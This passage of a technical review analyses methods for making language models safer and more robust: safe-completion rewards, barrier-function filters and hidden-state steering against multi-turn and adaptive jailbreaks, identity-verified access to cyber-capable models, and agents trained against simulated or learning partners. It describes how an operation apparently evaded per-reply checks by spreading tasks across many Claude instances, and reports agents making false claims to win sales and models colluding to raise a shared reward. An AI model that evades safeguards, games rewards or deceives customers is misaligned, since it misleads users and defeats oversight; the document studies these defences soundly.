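The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, is high if the reply does what the user asked or if it serves the user's underlying goals in another way, for instance by suggesting a safer alternative. With invented scores for a dual-use request, the reward works like this:

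| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational details | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Unlike the DCGS reward, this formula gives a bare refusal almost no credit. It also has no term for the partner's intent. A false story doesn't make a dangerous reply safe, though it can still influence the scores because the models that assign them receive the prompt.

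Yuan and colleagues' stated aim is for the model to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores doesn't quite enforce that. If the full details scored 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, their reward would be 0.7, higher than the reward for the general guidance. The reward rules out severe violations but lets the model commit a borderline one to be more helpful.

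OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The old policy depended on whether the user was seeking instructions for something illegal, and the new one depends on whether the reply would make harm materially easier. Intent still matters in one case. If the user states a clear wish to do harm, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. It is sensible to take such an admission at face value because an adversary in Morris's model has no interest in making one, but the rule misses adversaries who hide their aims.

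### How it compares with refusal training

The researchers compared two pairs of models. The first pair was meant to differ only in the type of safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in their architecture, data and general ability. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, and each model answered each prompt four times.

In the controlled comparison, safe completion improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though its greater ability may explain some of the difference.

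Helpfulness rose in every group, most on malicious prompts, where the controlled pair differed by more than one point on a four-point scale. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1, a reply with safety advice scores 2 and one with suitable alternatives scores 3, so a model can gain a point or two just by refusing more constructively.

The scores also cover only replies that the grader judged safe. If a refusal-trained model answers some dual-use requests in full and refuses the rest, excluding unsafe replies removes many of its most helpful answers but keeps its refusals, so the model looks less helpful than it was. A separate evaluation avoids this problem by including unsafe replies. In it, people compared pairs of replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

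| | Refusal training (controlled) | Safe completion (controlled) | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the reply was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The best evidence for safe completion is that the reviewers preferred its replies while applying their own standards. The method also cut the share of replies they rated clearly unsafe by 33% in the controlled pair and 50% in the other.

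Models trained this way tend to do less harm when they fail. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe replies, so its rate of such harmful replies across all the prompts was less than a third of o3's. In the controlled pair, the training left safety on these prompts unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point.

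This approach withholds details from honest people who need them. When asked the neutral question about fireworks, GPT-5 left out the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a checklist and a circuit model without numbers. A licensed professional might have wanted those numbers. On the scale used in the nurse's example, that person gets bounded help worth 7 instead of full help worth 10, while someone the old policy would have refused goes from 0 to 7. Yuan and colleagues find a small net gain in helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts. But they inferred intent from the prompts alone, so they can't tell how many professionals went without something they needed.

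Judging replies one at a time would also have done little against GTG-1002, because each of its tasks looked legitimate. A stricter policy could treat any working attack tool as dangerous, whoever asks for it. But honest security testers need those tools too, and such a policy could not allow testers to have them without also allowing attackers to.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to offer explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, and tries to make refusals more constructive.

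### A boundary for the whole conversation

A defence against gradual attacks needs to follow the conversation from turn to turn. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrow one from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to keep a machine within safe limits. A car moving too fast to stop before it hits a wall is already in an unsafe state. A barrier function marks the boundary of the states from which the controller can still avoid a crash.

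To apply this to dialogue, the researchers turn each message from the partner into a list of numbers $u_k$ and each reply into another list $z_k$. Two small neural networks, $f$ and $g$, then learn to predict the replies:

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k), \qquad z_k = g(x_k, u_k).$$

The state $x_k$ summarises the conversation up to turn $k$. A third network predicts how harmful the reply to the next message will be on a scale from 1 to 5, and its output is

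$$h(x_{k-1}, u_k) = P(\text{unsafe}) - \max_{\text{safe scores}} P(\text{score}).$$

The quantity $h$ is the predicted probability of an unsafe score minus that of the most likely safe score. If the network gives probabilities of 0.40 to the unsafe score and 0.35, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03 to the safe ones, $h$ is 0.05. The filter blocks a message whenever $h + \eta$ is at least 0, and a higher threshold $\eta$ makes it more cautious. If $\eta$ is 0 or higher, the filter blocks the message in this example, even though the safe scores have a combined probability of 0.60.

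The barrier function looks for the worst message that could plausibly come next. If $U_{k-1}$ is the set of such messages at turn $k$, then

$$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u \in U_{k-1}} h(x,u) + \eta.$$

The conversation is invariantly safe if two things are true at every turn:

$$\phi_k(x_{k-1}) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{u \in U_{k-1}} \phi_{k+1}\big(f(x_{k-1},u)\big) < 0.$$

Under the first condition, no plausible message can obtain a harmful reply now. Under the second, no plausible message can move the conversation to a state where the next message could obtain one. Neither condition depends on the user's intent. A curious student and an adversary who send the same messages reach the same state.

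### From the theorem to a working filter

Nobody can list every plausible message, so Hu and colleagues assume that the attackers' messages in their training conversations are the worst ones possible at each point. They generated these conversations by running automated multi-turn attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, and had GPT-4o score each turn for harm. The network learns to predict these scores, and training penalises it for rating a safe turn as unsafe or an unsafe one as safe. Training also penalises it for predicting harm on the next turn while the attack is still at an early stage. The researchers don't know exactly when an attack becomes dangerous, so they leave the last three turns out of this second penalty.

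In use, the filter checks only the message that has just arrived, without searching for worse ones or testing the second condition. This limitation is less serious for a dialogue agent because, unlike the speeding car, it can refuse at any turn. If the network recognised every harmful message, checking each one on arrival would be enough. Tracking the state is useful in practice because it helps the network recognise a message that is harmful only because of what came before.

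The guarantee therefore applies to the learned model of the conversation, which can differ from the real one. The equation for $x_k$ contains the partner's messages but none of the agent's replies. The networks learned how GPT-3.5-turbo tended to respond, and the filter applies that pattern to every model it protects. If a newer model refuses at the third turn where GPT-3.5-turbo would have complied, the filter's state is the same as if the newer model had complied. The filter might then block a harmless follow-up. It might also miss the danger in a follow-up that builds on something the newer model revealed but GPT-3.5-turbo wouldn't have. This design does let the filter run in front of a model whose internal workings are private.

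### A small change in the threshold

Despite this limitation, the filter also worked with other models. At a threshold of 0.001, the average success rate of three attack methods fell from 63.0% to 20.7% with GPT-4o, from 49.5% to 19.3% with o1 and from 17.0% to 6.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Llama-3-8B, the filter also reduced the success rates of two attack methods absent from its training, one from 42.5% to 17.5% and the other from 40.5% to 15.0%.

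The results for two open models show the downside. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and XSTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model and threshold | Average attack success | MMLU score | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no filter | 42.7% | 66.0 | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, threshold 0 | 26.3% | 64.5 | 8.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, threshold 0.001 | 12.3% | 46.7 | 9.6% |
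| Phi-4, no filter | 37.2% | 78.5 | 8.7% |
| Phi-4, threshold 0 | 21.3% | 76.7 | 8.7% |
| Phi-4, threshold 0.001 | 9.7% | 56.1 | 10.0% |

Raising the threshold by a thousandth lowers each model's MMLU score by about 20 points. Compared with no filter, both scores fall by 29%, as would be expected if the filter, which doesn't inspect the model behind it, blocked the same three questions in ten for both. Hu and colleagues explain that it filters out unfamiliar general-knowledge questions that arrive without context. It could therefore block an exam question that an honest student asks at the start of a conversation, a problem that the small rise in XSTest refusals doesn't reveal.

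The network's outputs must lie very close to the boundary for such a small change to matter so much. In the paper's example, the filter blocks a message with a value of 0.0002 and passes its replacement at −0.0009, but it would have blocked both at a threshold of 0.001.

The strong results for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude all come from the stricter setting, and the paper doesn't report how the filter affected their MMLU scores. Protection can be weak at a threshold of 0. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the filter reduced one attack method's success rate only from 78.5% to 65.5%. Miah and colleagues also used a threshold of 0 when they compared the filter with TRACE.

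None of these tests used an adversary who knew about the filter. A filter that follows one conversation would also have processed only part of GTG-1002's work, because the operators spread that work over many instances of Claude.

### Steering the model's internal states

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions inside the language model. As the model writes, each token produces a hidden state, the kind of internal representation that the DCGS critic takes as input. The researchers train a small network $b$ to output positive values for hidden states from safe replies and negative values for those from unsafe replies. They label every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe, including its harmless opening words.

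If $b(h_t)$ is negative at some token, the method makes the smallest change that moves the state back towards the safe region. Write $d = h_t - h_{t-1}$ for the step that the model was about to take. The corrected step $u$ is the one that minimises

$$\|u - d\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(h_t)^{\top} u + \alpha\, b(h_t) \ge 0.$$

The gradient $\nabla b$ points in the direction in which $b$ rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. At the default $\alpha$ of 0.01, the condition requires $b$ to recover about 1% of its shortfall at each token, while an $\alpha$ of 1 requires it to recover the whole shortfall at once. The best correction has an exact formula, so it takes only 2.4 milliseconds per token on the smallest model. An earlier method that searches for the correction takes at least 140 milliseconds per token.

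Tran and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about how the state changes from one token to the next, the correction moves the state towards the region where $b$ is positive. They acknowledge that this guarantees safe text only if the network has learned the right boundary, and their tests give some idea of how often it hasn't.

| Model | Nine standard attack methods | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
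| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The training data came from the same standard methods as the test attacks, although the test used different harmful goals. The adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model, was new to the network. On Gemma, the defence scored perfectly against the familiar attacks but failed against more than half of the adaptive ones on average. That average is uncertain, with a spread of 23 points across five runs.

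Increasing the method's strength, $\alpha$, improves protection but harms honest users. With Qwen, raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 1 cuts the success of the adaptive attack from 25% to 3%, but refusals on XSTest rise from 29% to 77% and the MMLU score falls from 56 to 38. At the default strength, refusals rise by at most 4 points on any of the four models. The paper says that the method preserves the models' abilities. This is roughly true of three, but Qwen's score on school mathematics problems drops from 24.9% to 13.0%, and even a strength of 0.001 doesn't prevent the drop.

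The method needs access to the model's hidden states, so an operator can't add it to a model available only through a paid interface. It also corrects one reply at a time and, unlike the conversation filter, has no separate way to predict where a series of harmless replies will lead.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

Both kinds of barrier treat users who send the same messages the same way, so neither can allow an authorised tester something it blocks for a spy. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to distinguish between such users by checking who they are.

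OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). According to SQ Magazine, the program had separate levels of identity checks for individuals, enterprises and researchers. In April OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of security professionals and hundreds of teams. Members at the highest levels could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer restrictions on security work (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). OpenAI's stated principle is that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

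Anthropic started with a smaller group. In April it gave selected organisations access to its most capable model through Project Glasswing, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans for wider access in August. By October, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains, applicants could seek one of three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main evidence |
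|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business verification and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack tools | Proof such as an accreditation, certified testers or a redacted test report |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | A detailed review with the US government |

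Prohibited uses at every level include extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Users of the generally available models can still review code, fix known problems and look for vulnerabilities in their own software. However, users can also claim to own software without proof.

The levels make sense as a decision under uncertainty. Let $B$ be the benefit of giving full access to an honest applicant and $H$ the harm of giving it to an adversary. Full access is better than none only if the odds that the applicant is honest exceed $H/B$. Suppose the harm is 1,000 times the benefit and the odds start at 3 to 1. A credential as informative as the nurse's would raise them only to 27 to 1, far too low. Three independent credentials of that quality would raise them to 2,187 to 1. This is a reason to demand more evidence for more dangerous capabilities. But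 a state-backed group that can fake one document can probably fake the next, so the second and third credentials are weaker evidence against the applicants it is most important to exclude.

### What verification cannot show

These checks would have made GTG-1002's deception harder, since its operators would have needed more than a claim to work for a security firm. They might still have passed by using a front company or a real firm they controlled. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a redacted document from a recent job. A well-resourced group could assemble these, though it would take time and leave records investigators could follow.

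Proof of identity, like the nurse's credential, doesn't establish intent or permission. According to its help page, OpenAI limits the program to systems that users own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Its terms for government users also rule out offensive operations. Agreeing to these conditions doesn't prove that a network's owner has consented. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that confirmation also comes from the applicant.

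Both companies therefore keep other safeguards. By default, Anthropic stores members' data so that it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access. It also requires strong login security, which makes it harder for an outsider to take over a verified account. Anthropic's listed reasons for turning an organisation down include the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These rules address what might happen after approval, even if the applicant was honest when they applied.

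Verification also burdens honest users. Individuals may have to provide a government photo ID and a live selfie, and they can't apply for more than Defense Access, however skilled they are. The program isn't available on the free plan. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. The safeguards may still block permitted work by approved members. A self-taught researcher who can show her skill only through the quality of her questions gets the same restricted model as everyone else.

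## Customer service and bargaining: training against partners that learn

A company that can't verify what each customer wants can still train its agent on simulated difficult customers before deployment. Another language model usually plays the customer. If that model never changes, the agent learns what works on that model, which may not work on anyone else.

### What a fixed partner teaches

A value estimate averages over the replies the partner might make, so it depends on the partner as much as on the agent's own action. Suppose an agent selling cars can either press for a decision or answer questions first, with these invented success rates:

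| | Practice customer | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Press for a decision | 80% | 30% |
| Answer questions first | 60% | 55% |

The agent learns that pressing is worth 0.8, which is correct for the practice customer. With real customers, pressing is worth only 0.3, so the agent overestimates its value by 0.5. It also gets 0.25 less than it would by answering questions first. More practice would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

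Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, call this problem the static-counterpart mismatch and derive a formula for its size. With $J_{\text{train}}$ for the average reward against the practice partner and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ for the average against the partners the agent meets later,

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}} = \operatorname{Cov}(R,\, 1 - \bar{w}).$$

$R$ is the reward from a practice conversation, and $\bar{w}$ is the probability of that conversation with the later partners divided by its probability in practice. The covariance is positive when the agent earns its highest rewards in conversations that the later partners seldom have. For the agent that presses, $\bar{w}$ is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 if the customer agrees and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 if the customer refuses. The covariance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5, which equals the drop in reward.

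The calculation requires that the practice partner could say anything a later partner might, but the proof assumes the reverse, that later partners could say anything the practice partner says. A language model that samples its words gives every sentence some probability, so the formula still holds. But if real customers often say things that the practice customer says once in a million conversations, the agent will have learned almost nothing about how to answer them.

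Researchers noticed the effect in games well before they trained language models this way. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), pairs of agents learned a simple game together in several separate runs of the same training. Agents paired with a partner from another run scored 34.2% less than agents that kept their original partner. In games that required no coordination, changing partners made no difference.

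The best evidence for dialogue comes from tests with real people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant, varying only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the resulting assistants. An assistant trained with a model told to play a user earned more reward from that model, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 50.6% of the time (±4.2 points). When the simulated user had learned from real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time (±3.8 points).

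The better simulator also stayed fixed during training, so a fixed partner isn't always a bad one. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar gain when a learned simulator replaced GPT-5.5 as the practice partner. The agent improved with all nine of the other user models it was tested on, and its average score rose from 26.1 to 29.5. The practice partner should behave like the partners the agent will meet. Learning from past conversations can't guarantee this when those partners change tactics to suit the agent, which is a reason to practise against a partner that also learns.

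### A bank customer who hides the request

*RL-ADA* (Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji, 2026) trains a banking agent with 3 billion parameters against a simulated customer with 7 billion. The agent has six tools, which look up an account, list transactions, dispute a charge, check a card, move money or pass the customer to a human. It must match 78 kinds of request to these tools. For example, a customer who sees something odd on a statement might need to see a list of transactions or dispute a charge.

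The agent's reward has four parts:

$$r_{\text{agent}} = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{tool}} + r_{\text{env}} + r_{\text{end}}.$$

| Part | What earns or loses reward |
|---|---|
| Format | 0.5 for correctly structured output, −3 for output that the software can't read |
| Tool | 1 for the right tool, −1 for a wrong one, −1.5 for an invented one |
| Environment | Points for each correct step and a judge's final score, with −1.2 for skipping the identity check and −1.8 for never using the tool the customer needs |
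| End | 1 for ending the call after completing every step |

The customer's reward also has four parts:

$$r_{\text{customer}} = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{realism}} + r_{\text{conceal}} + r_{\text{misroute}}.$$

The customer earns reward for writing ordinary language and sounding like a real caller, and loses reward for naming the request outright. The most important term, $r_{\text{misroute}}$, is positive when the agent picks the wrong tool and negative when it picks the right one. The realism term keeps the customer from scoring well with nonsense, but the formula doesn't rule out messages too vague for even a human clerk to route.

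A real customer gains nothing from reaching the wrong department. The simulated customer is therefore more useful for testing how the agent handles honest people who explain themselves badly than for modeling a fraudster. The team tracks its fraud scenarios separately and excludes them from the agent's win rate.

The two sides take turns learning, with one retraining for 80 steps after each match while the other stays frozen. The retraining side uses transcripts of recent conversations, 70% failures and 30% successes, to work on its mistakes without forgetting what it could already do. The software cuts each transcript at every point where that side had to act, and the model writes several alternatives there (16 for the agent, 8 for the customer). As in TRACE, training makes alternatives that score above their group's average more likely. This method has no separate critic, but the group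 average serves a similar purpose and also depends on the partner in the transcripts.

According to the paper, the weaker side retrains. The agent won more than half of its conversations in every match, so "weaker" can't simply mean the side that lost more often. The order in which the two sides retrained fits a rule in which the agent retrains when its win rate is below 0.60 and the customer retrains otherwise.

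Training stops when the agent's win rate is at least 60% in two consecutive matches and differs by no more than 0.05 between them. It lasts at least three matches and at most eight.

The method removes the need to label new conversations, but it still uses existing labelled data, although the gains come without any according to the abstract. The agent first learned from demonstrations based on Banking77, a public collection of bank customers' questions labelled by intent. The tool reward also relies on a hand-made table that assigns each intent to a tool.

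### Five matches and twelve test scenarios

Each match consisted of 18 conversations in each of ten scenarios, and the win rates are averages over two runs.

| Match | Side that had just retrained | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neither | 0.59 |
| 2 | Agent | 0.68 |
| 3 | Customer | 0.56 |
| 4 | Agent | 0.64 |
| 5 | Customer | 0.62 |

The win rate rises each time the agent retrains and falls each time the customer does, as expected if both are learning. But each figure has a standard deviation of 0.08, and five numbers drawn at random would rise and fall in the same order 13% of the time. Narayanan and colleagues acknowledge that the number of matches and the noise limit what they can conclude from the pattern.

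The noise also undermines the stopping rule. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between two matches has a standard deviation of about 0.11. An unchanged true win rate would then pass the stability test only 34% of the time, and one that had changed by 0.10 would pass 24% of the time, so the rule barely distinguishes the two cases.

The paper treats stability as a stand-in for an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could gain much by changing its strategy. Even a precise win rate would not establish such an equilibrium, because the last match shows only how well the customer did after one more round of 80 steps. A customer with far more training might still find a weakness.

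A separate test compared the original agent with the final one on 12 fixed scenarios:

| Measure | Original agent | Final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 75% | 100% |
| Strict pass | 25% | 50% |
| Failure | 33% | 33% |
| Account looked up first | 58% | 83% |

To pass strictly, the agent must use the right tool, look up the account first, earn a total reward of at least 2 and end cleanly. The pass rate doubled, but only from three of 12 scenarios to six. The agent also routed all 12 correctly, but its true accuracy could still be about 78%, since an agent with that accuracy would get all 12 right one time in 20.

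The failure rate stayed the same because new kinds of failure replaced the old ones. The original agent tended to pass customers to a human when it should have filed a dispute or moved money. That mistake is easy to make because 38 of the 78 kinds of request do belong with a human. The final agent chose the right tool each time but failed on procedure or on the quality of the conversation. In the matches, however, it still misrouted some requests. One printed transcript shows it sending a customer to a human after a vague remark about possibly having ordered two drinks, when it should have disputed a duplicate charge.

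A 7-billion-parameter judge contributes to the rewards, and the team checked it on only 38 conversations. It was about as good as GPT-4o-mini at detecting whether a problem had been resolved (0.807 against 0.821, where 1 is perfect). None of these conversations came from the matches, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge performs when a customer is trying to mislead.

The paper also reports that the customer developed a tactic, "contextual camouflage", which hides the request among realistic details. Its evidence is that direct openings rose from 25 to 34 to 37 in samples of about 50 conversations, while vague ones fell. But the customer model was the same in the first two matches, so its training can't explain the rise from 25 to 34, which is most of the increase.

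The most important omission is a control agent trained further against the original customer. The final agent had 160 more training steps than the original, so its improvement may come more from the extra training than from facing a customer that learned.

### Training both sides of a sales call

Wang and colleagues at ByteDance compare fixed partners with learning ones. Their method, Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning (IB-RL), trains both sides on the same conversations, but each side has its own reward, group averages and updates, and learns only from its own words.

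Two measures keep the training stable. In 30% of cases, one side faces an older version of the other, so that both can still handle earlier tactics. In the sales task, the customer also updates half as often as the agent and in smaller steps. Without either measure, the sales agent's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds and its replies became repetitive templates.

In that task, the agent phones a possible car buyer and asks to add them on the messaging app WeChat. The customer earns reward for behaving realistically and deciding sensibly, and gains nothing by misleading the agent, so the task tests how the agent copes with a changing partner more than with a hostile one. In the tests, GPT-5.5 played customers with 500 profiles, and each agent called every customer three times.

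| Practice partner | At least one success in three calls | Average success per call |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed customer, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| Fixed customer, fine-tuned Qwen | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| Three fixed customers, chosen at random | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| Learning customer (IB-RL) | 89.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figures are in the middle column. The last column, calculated from the paper's other results, gives a better idea of what to expect from one call, and it shows a useful but modest 6-point lead for IB-RL. With a smaller 4-billion-parameter model, IB-RL raised the middle figure from 37.2% to 53.4%, but the rate of claims that the customer's file didn't support rose from 9.7% to 28.6%. Some of the smaller model's extra sales may therefore have come from false statements.

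The poor result with three fixed customers is surprising, because variety should help. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from two of the customers interfered with what it learned from the third. They conclude that variety can't replace a partner that changes gradually, but a single comparison is weak evidence for such a general claim.

Separate rewards were essential. When the two models shared one reward, they in effect learned to collude, falling into patterns that raised the reward without improving real sales, and success in the middle column dropped to 38.0%.

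### Bargaining with strangers

The second task is Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter agents reached a deal in 1,000 scenarios.

| Trained against | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
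|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| Learning partner, agent A | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| Learning partner, agent B | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The agent trained against Qwen shows the mismatch clearly, losing 30 points when it meets DeepSeek. The agent trained against DeepSeek does slightly better with GLM-5.2, which it never trained against, than with DeepSeek. By the paper's formula it has no mismatch with GLM-5.2, and only its 46.2% with a copy of itself suggests one. That figure is hard to interpret because two tough bargainers may fail to agree however well each handles other partners. DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches a deal with a copy of itself only 75.3% of the time.

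Agents A and B did better than the baseline with both outside models, even against DeepSeek, which the baseline had trained with. An agent can reach more agreements by giving too much away, so it helps to multiply the agreement rate by the share of the possible value the agent kept. Against GLM-5.2, the result is 0.56 for agent A and 0.63 for agent B, compared with 0.52 for the baseline. Against DeepSeek, both get 0.57, compared with 0.53. These gains are smaller than a rise in agreement from 86.4% to 98.4% suggests.

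Training together also gave the agents habits that worked best within the pair. A and B agreed 97.4% of the time with each other and about 71% with copies of themselves. In the sales task, the IB-RL agent got worse against an unchanging customer as training went on. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was adapting to a customer that kept changing, but it could equally mean that the agent was forgetting how to deal with the unchanging kind.

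### Making exploitation unprofitable

When bargaining lasts several rounds, an agent can respond to its partner's earlier behavior. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train agents that cooperate but are hard to exploit, and tests them on a game called Trust-and-Split.

Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both request a number of coins at the same time. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both hands and requests then become public, which exposes any lie about a hand.

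Suppose a fair player asks for everything with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one, while a greedy player always asks for everything. Over many rounds, their average payoffs would be:

| | Partner is fair | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fair player gets | 50 | 25 |
| Greedy player gets | 52.5 | 27.5 |

A greedy player gets slightly more than a fair one whatever the partner does, but two greedy players get barely half as much as two fair ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, every language model the team tried in this game learned to play greedily.

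Advantage Alignment changes the update. An advantage measures how much better a game went for a player than the average of other games with the same starting conditions. Let $A_t$ be the agent's own advantage at round $t$ and $B_t$ the partner's. Ordinary training makes an action more likely in proportion to $A_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A_t + \beta\gamma\, B_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A_k.$$

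The sum measures how well the agent has done so far, with more weight on recent rounds, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the new term. The term rewards actions that help the partner if the agent has done well, and actions that hurt the partner if the agent has done badly.

The paper sets $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.96$ for this game. A generous action might leave the agent 0.5 worse off and the partner 1 better off. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was 1, the total is $-0.5 + 1.84 = 1.34$, and training encourages generosity. If that advantage was −1, the total is $-0.5 - 1.84 = -2.34$, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to return good treatment and punish bad. The formula assumes that partners tend to choose whatever is worth most to them, so an agent can steer them by changing what each choice is worth.

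### How the agents fare against greedy partners

The researchers trained eight agents with different random seeds. For comparison, they trained greedy agents by ordinary reinforcement learning and cooperative ones by rewarding each player for the total payoff.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
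| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against greedy partners, an agent trained with Advantage Alignment scores only 1.3 points less than an agent that is greedy from the start, while one that always cooperates scores 10 points less. When both partners are trained with Advantage Alignment, each earns far more than a greedy agent would.

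The average of 41.6 covers eight agents, two of which became greedy. If those two averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. Agents trained this way also take advantage of partners who always cooperate, earning 44.9 to their 37.1. That would be a fault in a service agent, since the most trusting customers would get the worst deal.

In a harder test, researchers froze the finished agents and trained a new partner to earn as much as it could from them. The partner learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more. When a partner was trained the same way against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found a weakness within about 50 steps. It sometimes claimed that it deserved the coins because its scissors beat the other side's rock, and the much larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano accepted similar claims in a single run. Both OpenAI models were using low reasoning effort, so they might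 resist better if they reasoned for longer.

This is the strongest evidence of robustness among the three methods, because the partner could adapt to the particular agent it faced. But it covers only one kind of learner, with limited training. The method also seems fragile, since all three attempts to train a different model, Olmo3, broke down. Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee.

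Players in the game can retaliate because each round ends by revealing who lied and because the players meet again. A bank's agent seldom learns what a caller really wanted, and a dishonest caller can ring back under another name. The training also uses the partner's advantages, which designers can calculate only if they know the partner's payoffs.

### Partners outside the training run

Training against a partner that learns can show that an agent copes with the partners it met in training. Keeping past versions to train against widens that group. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) found that simulated fighters became too specialised if they trained for long against one opponent, and that drawing opponents from a pool made them more robust. But the same training process produces every opponent in the pool, so the whole pool may miss the same kinds of behaviour. Similarly,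 the control agents that had practised against one strong attacker lost half their score when they faced random noise.

Experiments with the board game Go show that a program can remain vulnerable even after repeated training against adversaries. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes nine rounds of training a version of the Go program KataGo against adversaries built to beat it. The final version defeated all eight earlier adversaries but was still vulnerable to a ninth, trained with only 26% as much computing power as KataGo's own training, and to others trained separately. Searching further ahead before each move helped somewhat. Go opponents must at least follow the rules and can't hide what they want, whereas a bank's agent has to deal with whatever a caller types.

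## Joint work with partners who mislead without attacking

Most people who give an agent the wrong idea don't mean to. They leave something out, describe it badly, believe something false or change their minds halfway through. They gain nothing from the agent's mistake, so the agent can try remedies that would be naive with a deceiver, such as asking what they meant.

### Keeping a running estimate of what the partner wants

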